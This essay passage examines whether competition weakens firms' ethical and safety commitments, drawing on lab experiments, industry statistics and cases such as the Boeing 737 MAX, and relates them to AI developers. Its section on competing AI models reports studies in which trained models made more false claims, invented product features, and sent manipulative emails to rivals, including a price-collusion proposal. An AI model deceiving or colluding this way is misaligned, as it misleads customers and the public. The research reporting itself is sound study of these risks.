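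The Chinese result was also easy to change. When participants discussed the harmful side effects of products before trading, the responsible product's share in China rose to nearly 50%, about the same as in Switzerland without discussion. Bartling attributes the rise to people learning what others thought and reaching a shared view of what was right.

This is hard to apply to AI mainly because the participants knew the cheap product could hurt someone. Chatbot users seldom know this about a product, so they can't choose to pay more for a safer one.

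### When the replacement excuse fails

A shared view of what is right also seems to limit the excuse that someone else will act if you don't. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports experiments in which participants could take a selfish action, and in some conditions knew that another participant could take it if they declined. The possible replacement made participants more willing to act selfishly only when there was no social norm classing the action as immoral.

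People can still violate a clear norm, though. In the leprosy experiment, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir asked 62 other students how most people would judge someone who took 20 francs and so prevented the donation. All but one expected others to call it inappropriate. Yet about two in five participants gave up the donation for 10 francs or less in a single round. A strong norm seems to protect a promise from one particular argument, but people can still break it for money.

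If this carries over to companies, rivals' behaviour should have the least effect on promises that almost everyone would condemn a company for breaking, such as protecting children from sexual material. It should have more effect where people have no settled view, such as on whether a safety test should last ten days or thirty, or whether a company should stop development while others continue. Anthropic's pledge to pause was of this second kind, and one of its executives defended dropping it by pointing to competitors.

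But if every company shortens its tests, short tests may come to look normal, and the protection that norms provide would weaken over time. An experiment that lasts about an hour can't detect this.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

People drew opposite conclusions from the mouse experiment depending on how they interpreted its design. In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues measured how much the design matters. They invited research teams to build online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. Each experiment had to include one group that competed and one that didn't, use real money, and avoid deceiving participants. Teams could decide what counted as competition and as moral behaviour. The organisers picked 50 of the 95 submitted designs at random, and 45 teams delivered working software. In January 2022, 18,123 people took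 part, about 400 per design.

In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores for £0.10 per correct answer. Those in the competitive group got another £0.70 if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen stranger. The team measured how much people exaggerated. In another design, people in groups of 25 competed for £10 by positioning sliders on a screen. Each person then decided how much of a separate £0.50 to give to charity.

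Across all designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The average effect was a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation) of −0.086, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.144 to −0.027. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who competed would behave better about 48 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect. By a standard conversion, the gap between Falk and Szech's individuals and pairs is about 0.6, roughly seven times as large.

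The results also differed between designs. At the 5% significance level, competition worsened behaviour in seven designs, improved it in two, and had no clear effect in the other 36. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, more than one and a half times the average sampling error. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about three in ten designs would show competition improving behaviour even with unlimited participants.

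We can therefore learn very little about competition in general from a single experiment. The result for one design picked at random from the 45 could be expected to fall anywhere between −0.477 and 0.308, from a moderate harm to a small benefit. Recruiting more participants would barely narrow this range. The same limit applies to Falk and Szech's experiment, the leprosy experiment that corrected it, and the Swiss and Chinese markets.

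It is unclear why the designs produced different results. Huber and colleagues classified them by the type of moral behaviour, whether winning paid money, and whether bad behaviour helped people win. Together, these features explained only 6.4% of the variation in results. It is surprising that the last one explained so little, because race models predict that competition erodes standards precisely when lowering them helps a company win. But 45 designs are too few to rule out a real difference between those where bad behaviour helped people win and those where it didn't.

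The average may also be even closer to zero. In four designs, people dropped out of the two groups at different rates, and the average for the other 41 was −0.066. The half of the designs that other teams rated higher showed no clear effect. But people competed online against strangers for little or no money, which may have made the competition feel unimportant.

### AI models that compete for customers

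In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. A different model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false claims and other harms.

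The headline figures pair a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. In the sales and election pairs, however, the gain and the harm come from different models or training methods. The table covers only models trained with text feedback and gives both figures for the same model. The gain is how far above 50% the trained model's win rate was against its untrained version.

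| Task | Model | Gain (percentage points) | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, where its posts became both more accurate and more popular. In absolute terms, the 188.6% rise amounts to about three more false posts per hundred, and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing to about three more pitches per thousand. Both models also wrote more populist campaign statements and more posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour.

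Like the simulated audience, real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 56% of 925 paired comparisons. The harms depended more on the audience than the gains did. When El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described only by traits such as age and income, deceptive marketing and populism still rose by an average of 18% and 19%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

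A more basic objection is that this experiment contains no rival company. During training, each model competed only against its own second draft, and El and Zou measured the rise in false claims relative to the untrained model. A monopolist that trained its model to please an audience might have seen the same rise. This objection may matter less than it seems for AI companies, because competition for users gives them a strong reason to train models this way.

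Later tests of related ideas in other settings have had mixed results. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models trained only to maximise their own gains in bargaining became deceptive without any reward for deception. Their language stayed bland, but they made offers that the other side would have been better off refusing. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no clear change after 50 steps of reward training. The rate of deception rose by two percentage points with a business reward and fell by two with an honesty reward. The training may have been too short to show an effect.

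*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying competition itself. In the experiment, four AI models wrote product listings for competing brands, and the researchers varied how many products the brands had in common. The models invented few features when their product was distinctive and many more when rivals sold nearly the same thing. Under competitive pressure, models told to be honest still invented 63–80% of the features they added. The only wording that helped much was a warning that lying would damage the seller's reputation, and it worked on only two of the four models.

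Even when customers' complaints lowered a seller's reputation and sales, the models went on inventing features at almost the same rate. They improved only when each fall in reputation was also followed by a short note that asked them to reconsider what might have caused it, without mentioning honesty. When the models kept the lesson in memory, the rate of invented features fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. This suggests that market penalties can fail to reduce dishonesty if sellers don't connect their losses with what they did.

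*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied misconduct between competitors. Thirteen leading models ran rival vending-machine businesses in 20 simulations, each covering a year. Of the 2,583 emails the models sent one another, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts at collusion. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to a rival that they both charge $2.50 for standard snacks.

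The odds of a bad email were 1.65 times as high when the other side had recently sent one, and 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock. The first result resembles the race game in which a player has less reason to stay safe once its rival is unsafe. Falling revenue, a more direct sign of competitive pressure, had no detectable effect. Li and colleagues did not measure misconduct in a market without rivals, so we can't tell how much of the misconduct was due to competition. Many of the false claims may have been mistakes, since the models' recorded reasoning confirmed a bad intention in only 33 of 218 cases.

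Competition can also favour the better-behaved model. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten AI agents competed in a tournament for karma, a score that measures an online community's approval. The three agents that chose harmful content least often took the top three places, and the two that chose it most often came last. Nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices. The community removed many of the harmful posts, whereas the AI buyers that Yang and colleagues tested preferred listings with invented features to honest ones. Whether competition rewards honesty therefore depends on whether the audience can recognise dishonesty and punishes it.

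### From a short game to a company

The participants in these games risked a few euros or pounds, while Anthropic says its dispute with the Pentagon has cost it billions of dollars. It isn't obvious whether larger stakes make moral behaviour more or less likely. Keeping a promise costs more when more money is at stake, but a company that breaks one may also face lawsuits, bad press and resignations, which none of the participants faced. Responsibility in a company is also spread over many people, each of whom may feel less guilty than a student deciding alone about a mouse.

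The games also leave out the severe losses that companies can face in a market. A participant who refuses the money goes home with a little less, but a company that refuses can lose its investors or close. Shleifer's argument that competition leaves owners without the money to act on their principles depends on such losses, so these experiments barely test it. The small average effect in the 45 designs measures how competition changes people's choices during a single session, so it is weak evidence of how often markets replace scrupulous companies with less scrupulous ones.

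Experiments are better at identifying causes than at predicting how large an effect will be in a company. Using random assignment, Bartling and his colleagues showed that repetition, not the market, produced most of the gap that Falk and Szech had found. Researchers can rarely separate causes this clearly using company records. But results varied widely across 45 online games, so they could easily vary more between a game and a company.

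The experiments on AI models are closer to actual AI development, because companies do train chatbots on what users prefer and then sell them. However, they measure how models behave, not whether companies keep their commitments. A company that tests its model after such training could find the extra false claims and decide not to release it. Competition would have weakened the company's commitment only if the company skipped the test or released the model anyway.

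## Statistical studies of other industries

Economists can follow thousands of real firms for years, but nobody assigns firms to competitive markets at random. A busy street attracts more garages, for example, and the cars there may also be different, which could explain differences in how the garages behave. A statistical study of competition is therefore only as convincing as its *source of variation*, the reason some firms in the data face more rivals than others.

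### When customers want leniency

New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested, and private garages do most of the testing. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can by passing cars that should fail. On cars built since 1996, the test reads faults from the car's own computer. A mechanic can erase the stored faults beforehand, and some cars then pass before the computer detects the problem again. Garages have good reason to do this, because drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year, and the garages lost their repair business too.

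Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. They compared garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. With each extra rival, the pass rate rose by 0.089 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this meant that garages passed slightly more than 1% of the cars that would otherwise have failed. They estimated that competition led to at least 39,000 such passes over the four years, equal to about 2% of all failures.

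The main threat to this result is that garages choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues accept that they can't prove cause and effect. Several comparisons still support their explanation. After a mechanic erases the faults, some of the computer's self-checks remain incomplete. The rules allow two incomplete checks on cars from 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars, so cheating is harder on the newer ones. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. New garages, which still had to win customers, responded about four times as strongly as established ones. Rivals had no clear effect on the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

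Some 442 facilities test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and don't compete for customers. Bennett and colleagues expected nearby garages to make no difference to these facilities, but the facilities' pass rate fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each nearby garage. Competition can't explain this, so something else about dense areas seems to matter, perhaps how people drive there. If it also lowers pass rates at ordinary garages, the true effect of competition is larger than the estimate, but vehicle fleets may just be unusual.

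Passing a failing car was also illegal for every garage in the state. Inspectors carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Economic theory predicts that duties last longest when they bind every competitor, but these garages could break the law with little risk of detection. The stricter limit on newer cars seems to have protected the test more than the threat of punishment did.

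Credit ratings have a similar problem. A company that sells bonds pays an agency to grade how likely it is to repay, and investors read the grade for free. The company wants a high grade, while investors want an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, growing faster in some industries than in others.

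In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the older agencies' ratings of firms were 0.19 of a step higher on average, roughly equivalent to moving one firm in five up a step, such as from A− to A. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Firms that S&P graded as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it graded as safe where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high. Ratings rose more for firms with more debt, which have the most to gain from a good grade.

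Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the credit rating agencies' concern for their reputations. An agency that resists a client's wishes loses money now and is repaid later, when investors have learned to trust it. A new rival reduces those later profits. Feedback is also slow, since many bonds mature ten or even twenty years after agencies first rate them.

Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing in ways that also raised ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that it grew faster where borrowing or profits were rising. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found that the link between Fitch's share and ratings disappeared after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence on ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence on garages. Results for government bonds are also mixed. *Does competition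 improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did, even though DBRS was fairly lenient.

Who pays the new competitor may matter more. Egan-Jones is a rating agency that charges investors instead of the companies it rates. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of each firm before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more informative and responded more to changes in risk, which Xia attributes to S&P's greater concern for its reputation. According to Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's. Competition from an agency whose customers wanted accuracy was apparently enough to make S&P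 more careful, even though that agency's own ratings were less accurate.

### When being first pays

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. A public archive, the Protein Data Bank, scores each structure on how precise it is and how well it fits the experimental data. These scores measure how carefully a team worked separately from how important the work was, which is rare in science.

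Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used facts that scientists knew before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers on it, to predict how many citations each protein structure would attract. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished the higher-ranked structures more than two months sooner, but at a quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

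Important proteins may also be harder to study, which could explain the lower quality of their structures, but adjusting for complexity hardly changed the results. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to cover a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about priority, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty were the explanation, the link between importance and low quality should have been just as strong for these groups, but it was weaker. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks when they believed a project was very competitive.

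Later teams made up most of the lost quality. But improving a structure usually takes a new experiment, and repeating a typical one costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that others had rushed.

### When competition improves conduct

From the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, American states lifted restrictions on banks at different times. This made it easier for new firms in other industries to start up and compete with existing employers for workers. *Bank Deregulation and Racial Inequality in America* (Levine, Rubinstein and Levkov, 2014) compared wages across states and years and found that deregulation raised Black workers' relative pay where employers' racial bias was strong enough. Gary Becker's theory of discrimination predicts this effect even if nobody's attitudes change.

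States chose when to deregulate, and better banking may have helped Black workers in other ways, such as by strengthening the local economy. But a stronger economy alone wouldn't obviously help them more where employers were more prejudiced, so the larger gains in those places make Becker's explanation more plausible. Those places may also have differed in other ways.

Tariff cuts also change how much competition firms face, because they expose domestic firms to foreign rivals. Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, studied large tariff cuts in American manufacturing between 1992 and 2005, comparing changes in the companies exposed by the cuts with changes in other companies over the same period. The exposed companies did more corporate social responsibility work, a loose term that covers the treatment of workers and the environment.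 Flammer concludes that they were trying to stand out from their foreign rivals. The comparison assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the cuts, which may be wrong if governments chose to expose industries that were already different. Companies that want to stand out also have the most reason to improve what customers notice, so a rise in such work doesn't rule out worse conduct elsewhere.

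*Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility*, which covers firms in 48 countries from 2002 to 2015, also finds that firms did more social responsibility work as competition laws became stricter. According to a 2020 summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the effect was about twice as large in countries with stronger social norms in favour of such work as in the whole sample.

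In *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023) combined the patents of 7,060 firms in the car industry across 25 countries with data on how much people would pay to protect the environment. Firms patented more clean technology when their customers cared more about the environment, especially in more competitive markets. Plausible increases in concern and competition together could encourage clean innovation as much as a large rise in fuel prices. In their model, firms make greener products partly to escape a price war, which works only if buyers will pay extra for them. The main difficulty is that people who care about the environment may also vote for stricter environmental laws, which could lead to the same patents.

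Competition may worsen firms' environmental performance where buyers won't pay extra for greener products. *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance?* finds that Chinese firms facing more competition had worse environmental records, and that they mostly couldn't escape competition by being greener. This is consistent with the results of Bartling, Weber and Yao's laboratory markets in China.

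### What buyers see and what they want

In the table, the "buyer" is whoever rewards the conduct: the driver, the company that sells the bond, the journals and readers who give scientists credit, or a firm's ordinary customers.

| Study | Who bears the harm | Can the buyer see it? | Does the buyer want the harmful service? | Effect of competition on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues: emissions tests | People who breathe the air | Partly: the driver sees the result but not always the cheating | Yes | Worse |
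| Becker and Milbourn: credit ratings | Investors | Largely: the company knows its own finances | Yes | Worse, but disputed |
| Hill and Stein: protein structures | Scientists who use the structures | Yes, if they check the scores | No, but they reward speed | Worse |
| Levine and colleagues: racial wage gap | Black workers | Rarely | No | Better where bias was strong |
| Flammer: social responsibility | Workers, communities, the environment | Partly | Often not | Better |
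| Aghion and colleagues: clean innovation | People affected by pollution | Partly | Not if they care about the environment | Better where buyers care |

Competition gives buyers more of whatever they reward. It makes cars cleaner when buyers will pay for that, but it makes tests and ratings less accurate when buyers want a false pass or a generous rating. It probably also reduces good conduct that buyers can't see, because they can't reward it.

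The wage study doesn't fit that last expectation. Customers seldom know how a firm pays its Black and white workers, yet competition narrowed the pay gap, because discrimination costs the employer money, whereas a lenient emissions test brings money in. Workplace injuries may be similar, since customers rarely see them but employers often pay for them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) reports that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries.

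The protein structures are the worst fit because competition lowered their quality even though scientists want accurate structures and can look up the quality scores. Hill and Stein found a similar drop among structures published in the same journal, which is evidence against blaming reviewers at prestigious general journals for failing to judge the technical work. A better explanation is that readers value quality but give much more credit for being first, so a scientist loses much less by publishing a rough structure than by publishing second. Buyers who can see quality will protect it only if they reward it more than they reward speed.

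Six studies are too few to establish this pattern, especially since a pattern is easy to find after seeing the results. The best independent check is Xia's study, in which the industry stayed the same but the new competitor had different customers. S&P's ratings then improved, as the pattern predicts. There is less evidence about harm that buyers would reject if they could see it. None of the six studies clearly shows competition making such harm worse, perhaps because conduct that nobody can see leaves little data.

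### How far AI resembles these markets

Chatbots that flatter their users resemble the garages most closely. Users like being flattered, just as drivers like getting a pass, and the makers of free chatbots, like New York's garages, can't compete by cutting prices. Bennett and colleagues warn that fixing prices can remove the legitimate ways to compete and leave firms with the illegitimate ones. An important difference is that drivers know what they are getting, while a user who found out that a chatbot's praise was empty might stop wanting it.

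Outside safety testing of AI could develop the same weaknesses as credit ratings. If developers choose and pay the auditors for the audits they promised in the White House accord, more competition among auditors could make those audits more lenient, because strict auditors would lose clients. Xia's result suggests that having at least one capable auditor paid by people who want to know about problems, such as insurers, would partly remedy this. Lenient audits would take even longer to detect than lenient bond ratings. Companies default often enough for investors to learn which agency was too generous, but an auditor that overlooks a rare danger may look competent for years.

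The race to build frontier models most resembles the race to solve protein structures. In both, the first to finish gains more than those who follow, and the most promising projects attract the most competition. If the comparison holds, developers will rush testing most on the models that matter most. Publishing test results wouldn't be enough to stop them, since teams rushed protein structures even though the scores were public. The consequences could also be much worse, because later teams can replace a poor protein structure but can't undo harm a model has already caused.

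New York also had thousands of garages, while only a few companies build frontier models. Bennett and colleagues estimate that a garage's first nearby rival had about three times the average effect, and they detected no further increase after the sixth. Leading AI companies already have several strong rivals, so if they behave like garages, gaining or losing one would change little.

Economists could study these industries statistically because they had many firms and a measure of conduct that the firms did not control, such as defaults or the archive's quality scores. Frontier AI has too few companies for this kind of analysis and no agreed score for how thoroughly a company tested a model. For now, researchers have to study the effects of competition on AI developers case by case.

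## Historical cases of companies and scientists under pressure

Courts, legislators and historians have examined the internal records of several older industries far more fully than anyone has examined those of an AI company. These records can show what people knew and feared before a decision, which statistics rarely can. But nobody can observe what would have happened without a rival, so any estimate of competition's role rests partly on judgment.

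### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a short-haul jet with up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing expected to respond with an entirely new aircraft. The following spring, the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, called Boeing to warn that the airline was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. By August Boeing had decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

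Boeing was legally required to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the 737 MAX was safe. The FAA would also decide how much retraining pilots of older 737s needed, and Boeing badly wanted to avoid simulator training. In December 2011, Boeing agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required it. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could cost Boeing up to $391 million even at the minimum discount.

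The larger engines changed how the plane handled, and Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this test, though the rules did not require it to. In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 managers gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without knowing about the change.

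MCAS relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Between the crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying.

Competition with Airbus explains why Boeing updated an old plane in a hurry and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulators, but it explains less well why Boeing accepted so much danger to do so. Between 2013 and 2019, Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back shares, more than a hundred times the largest possible penalty under the Southwest contract. Boeing therefore differed from Shleifer's owners, who behave badly because they can no longer afford to act on their principles. Current and former employees told the committee that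 finance had gradually displaced engineering since Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. Investigators had also found flawed safety assumptions and weak FAA oversight behind battery fires on the Boeing 787, which Boeing began developing years before Airbus launched the A320neo.

The regulator's weakness also mattered. The FAA let Boeing employees carry out some of its checks, and at least four of those employees knew about the ten-second test and did not report it. A better-informed regulator might have made Boeing fix MCAS or train pilots to handle it, even with the same competition from its rival.

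### The Ford Pinto

In the late 1960s Volkswagen and Japanese manufacturers were winning American buyers with small, cheap cars. Ford wanted its own, the Pinto, to weigh less than 2,000 pounds and cost less than $2,000. In 1980 the law professor Richard Epstein reported that critics had accused Ford of "undue haste". *Pinto Madness* (1977), the magazine article by Mark Dowie that made the car notorious, said Ford had allowed about 25 months for development instead of the usual 43.

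Ford had made no specific promise about the Pinto's fuel tank, and no federal standard yet covered fuel leaks in rear-end collisions, so Ford had only the general legal duty not to sell an unreasonably dangerous product. Its engineers put the tank behind the rear axle, as was common in American cars, but left little space to absorb a crash. Prototypes leaked fuel in Ford's tests, and Ford started selling the car in 1970 without the inexpensive changes that would have reduced the danger.

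Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars in 1978. An Indiana jury acquitted it of reckless homicide in 1980. The next year, in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for a boy who had been badly burned.

In 1973, Ford wrote a memo that set $137 million in costs against $49.5 million in benefits, valuing each life at about $200,000. In the popular version of the story, the memo shows Ford calculating that paying for deaths in the Pinto would be cheaper than spending $11 per car on a safer tank. But *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, showed that Ford wrote the memo for federal regulators, who supplied the value of a life. It covered cars from every American manufacturer and concerned fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The Pinto had also been on sale for about three years by then,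 so Ford's engineers can't have used the memo to design it.

Schwartz also found far fewer deaths than the legend suggests, which led a columnist at the trade publication WardsAuto to withdraw a remark about exploding Pintos. Overlawyered's *The myth of the Pinto case* (2005), a post on a blog critical of American litigation, suggests that supporters of broad product liability found the story "too good to check". This correction does not clear Ford, because the evidence from its crash tests did not depend on the memo.

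The correction makes it harder to blame competition. Automobile and American Life (2016), a blog on car history, concludes that the Pinto was not exceptionally safe but "not an outlier" either. If cars developed at a normal pace were about as dangerous, Ford's rush can't have made much difference. But competition on price may have kept safety low in all small cars, and comparing the Pinto with its rivals can't rule this out. From the 1977 models onwards, Ford and its rivals all had to meet a federal standard for rear-end collisions, and Ford modified the Pinto to comply.

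### Responsible Care

Chemical companies compete for customers but share a reputation. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Each company would benefit if the others became cleaner, but would save money by not making the same changes.

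In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created the Responsible Care program and made it a condition of membership. Members adopted six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes required members to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much.

Each company then decided how hard to try. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress every year, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short by the time *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined the results.

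King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product. Companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that didn't. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the safest conclusion is that membership did not help.

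The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. It improved faster after 1990, but almost entirely because of companies that weren't members of Responsible Care. The program may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to those companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier by comparison.

The industry responded to the study by pointing to "a modernized management system", according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 members also had to get certification from an outside body. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party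 certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* found none on accidents either, using 1,136 facilities over the same period. These results cast doubt on King's later suggestion, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that the research had helped the programme achieve its promise. A likely reason for the results is that certifiers checked whether a company had a management system, and a company can have one without polluting less.

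None of these studies compared companies facing more competition with companies facing less, so they can't show how much competition contributed. Companies that share a reputation would be tempted to rely on each other's efforts even if they never competed for customers. King and Lenox offer a suggestive comparison with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which seems to have reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, government regulation limited competition among them, and a federal regulator could shut down a plant that the institute reported. Any of these differences could explain its success.

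### The Bermuda Principles

In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter founded Celera Genomics to sequence the human genome faster than the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort by laboratories in several countries. Celera planned to sell access to its data. The public laboratories were already giving theirs away under the Bermuda Principles, a February 1996 agreement to put new human DNA sequences online every day for anyone to use. An earlier American policy had let laboratories wait up to six months before releasing their data.

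Celera could add the public Human Genome Project's free data to its own each day without giving anything back, so the project had to decide whether to keep helping a competitor. It kept releasing its data, and in 1998 it extended its daily release rule to the animals and microbes it was also sequencing. The two sides announced draft genomes together in June 2000, and daily release later became a model for other large projects in biology.

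The daily-release rule survived partly because of the project's main funders. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, funded 90% of the project's human sequencing. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) argues that the principles depended on their influence. Germany, France and Japan had policies that conflicted with daily release, and had to make exceptions to stay in the project. When the laboratories met again in 1997, they asked funding agencies to ensure that everyone followed the principles, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*.

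Daily release also let laboratories check each other's work and avoid duplicating it, as biologists had learned from earlier projects on a tiny worm. It also addressed the fear that gene patents would hold back research, since it is harder to patent a sequence that is already public. Competition from companies may therefore have strengthened the promise, because publishing quickly was one way to stop them from owning the genome. Celera can't have inspired the rule, which predated the company by two years.

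The same project did worse at getting consent from the people whose DNA it used. Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project* (2024), based on more than 100 emails, letters and other documents, reports that senior officials strayed from their own guiding principles. Some of the DNA came from a cadaver and some from one of the project's scientists. Undark attributes the lapses to accelerated timelines and to the project's experimental protocols, so haste was probably only part of the cause. But the contrast fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory that effort goes where others can measure it, since anyone could check each day whether a laboratory had released its data, while the evidence about donors was in private files.

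### The vaccine makers' pledge

In the summer of 2020, drug companies were racing to produce the first COVID-19 vaccine. President Trump wanted one before the November election, and many people feared that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, would give in to political pressure. Russia approved a vaccine in August without waiting for a large trial.

On 8 September the heads of nine competing vaccine makers, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, jointly promised to apply for approval or emergency use only "after demonstrating safety and efficacy through a Phase 3 clinical study", Dyer's *Covid-19* reported. Phase 3 is the last and largest stage of testing, and here it involved about 30,000 people, according to Good Morning America's *COVID-19 vaccine makers issue rare safety pledge*. The study also had to meet the requirements of regulators such as the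 FDA.

Fierce Biotech's *COVID-19 vaccine CEOs vow to wait for phase 3 data* described the timetable of Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech as the most aggressive. The two companies therefore had the most to gain from applying early, but they waited for results from a large trial. Pfizer announced its first results six days after the election, applied to the FDA on 20 November and received emergency authorisation on 11 December. Moderna applied ten days after Pfizer, also with results from a large trial.

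The promise to run long safety tests held, although economic theory predicts that such promises are among the first to fail in a race. In the worked example with four promises, a company can keep a test without falling behind as long as its rival has to wait too. The FDA made every company in the American market wait, and a Russian approval gave no company a head start with American buyers. In October the FDA asked for at least two months of follow-up data on half the participants after their last dose, which made authorisation before the election almost impossible.

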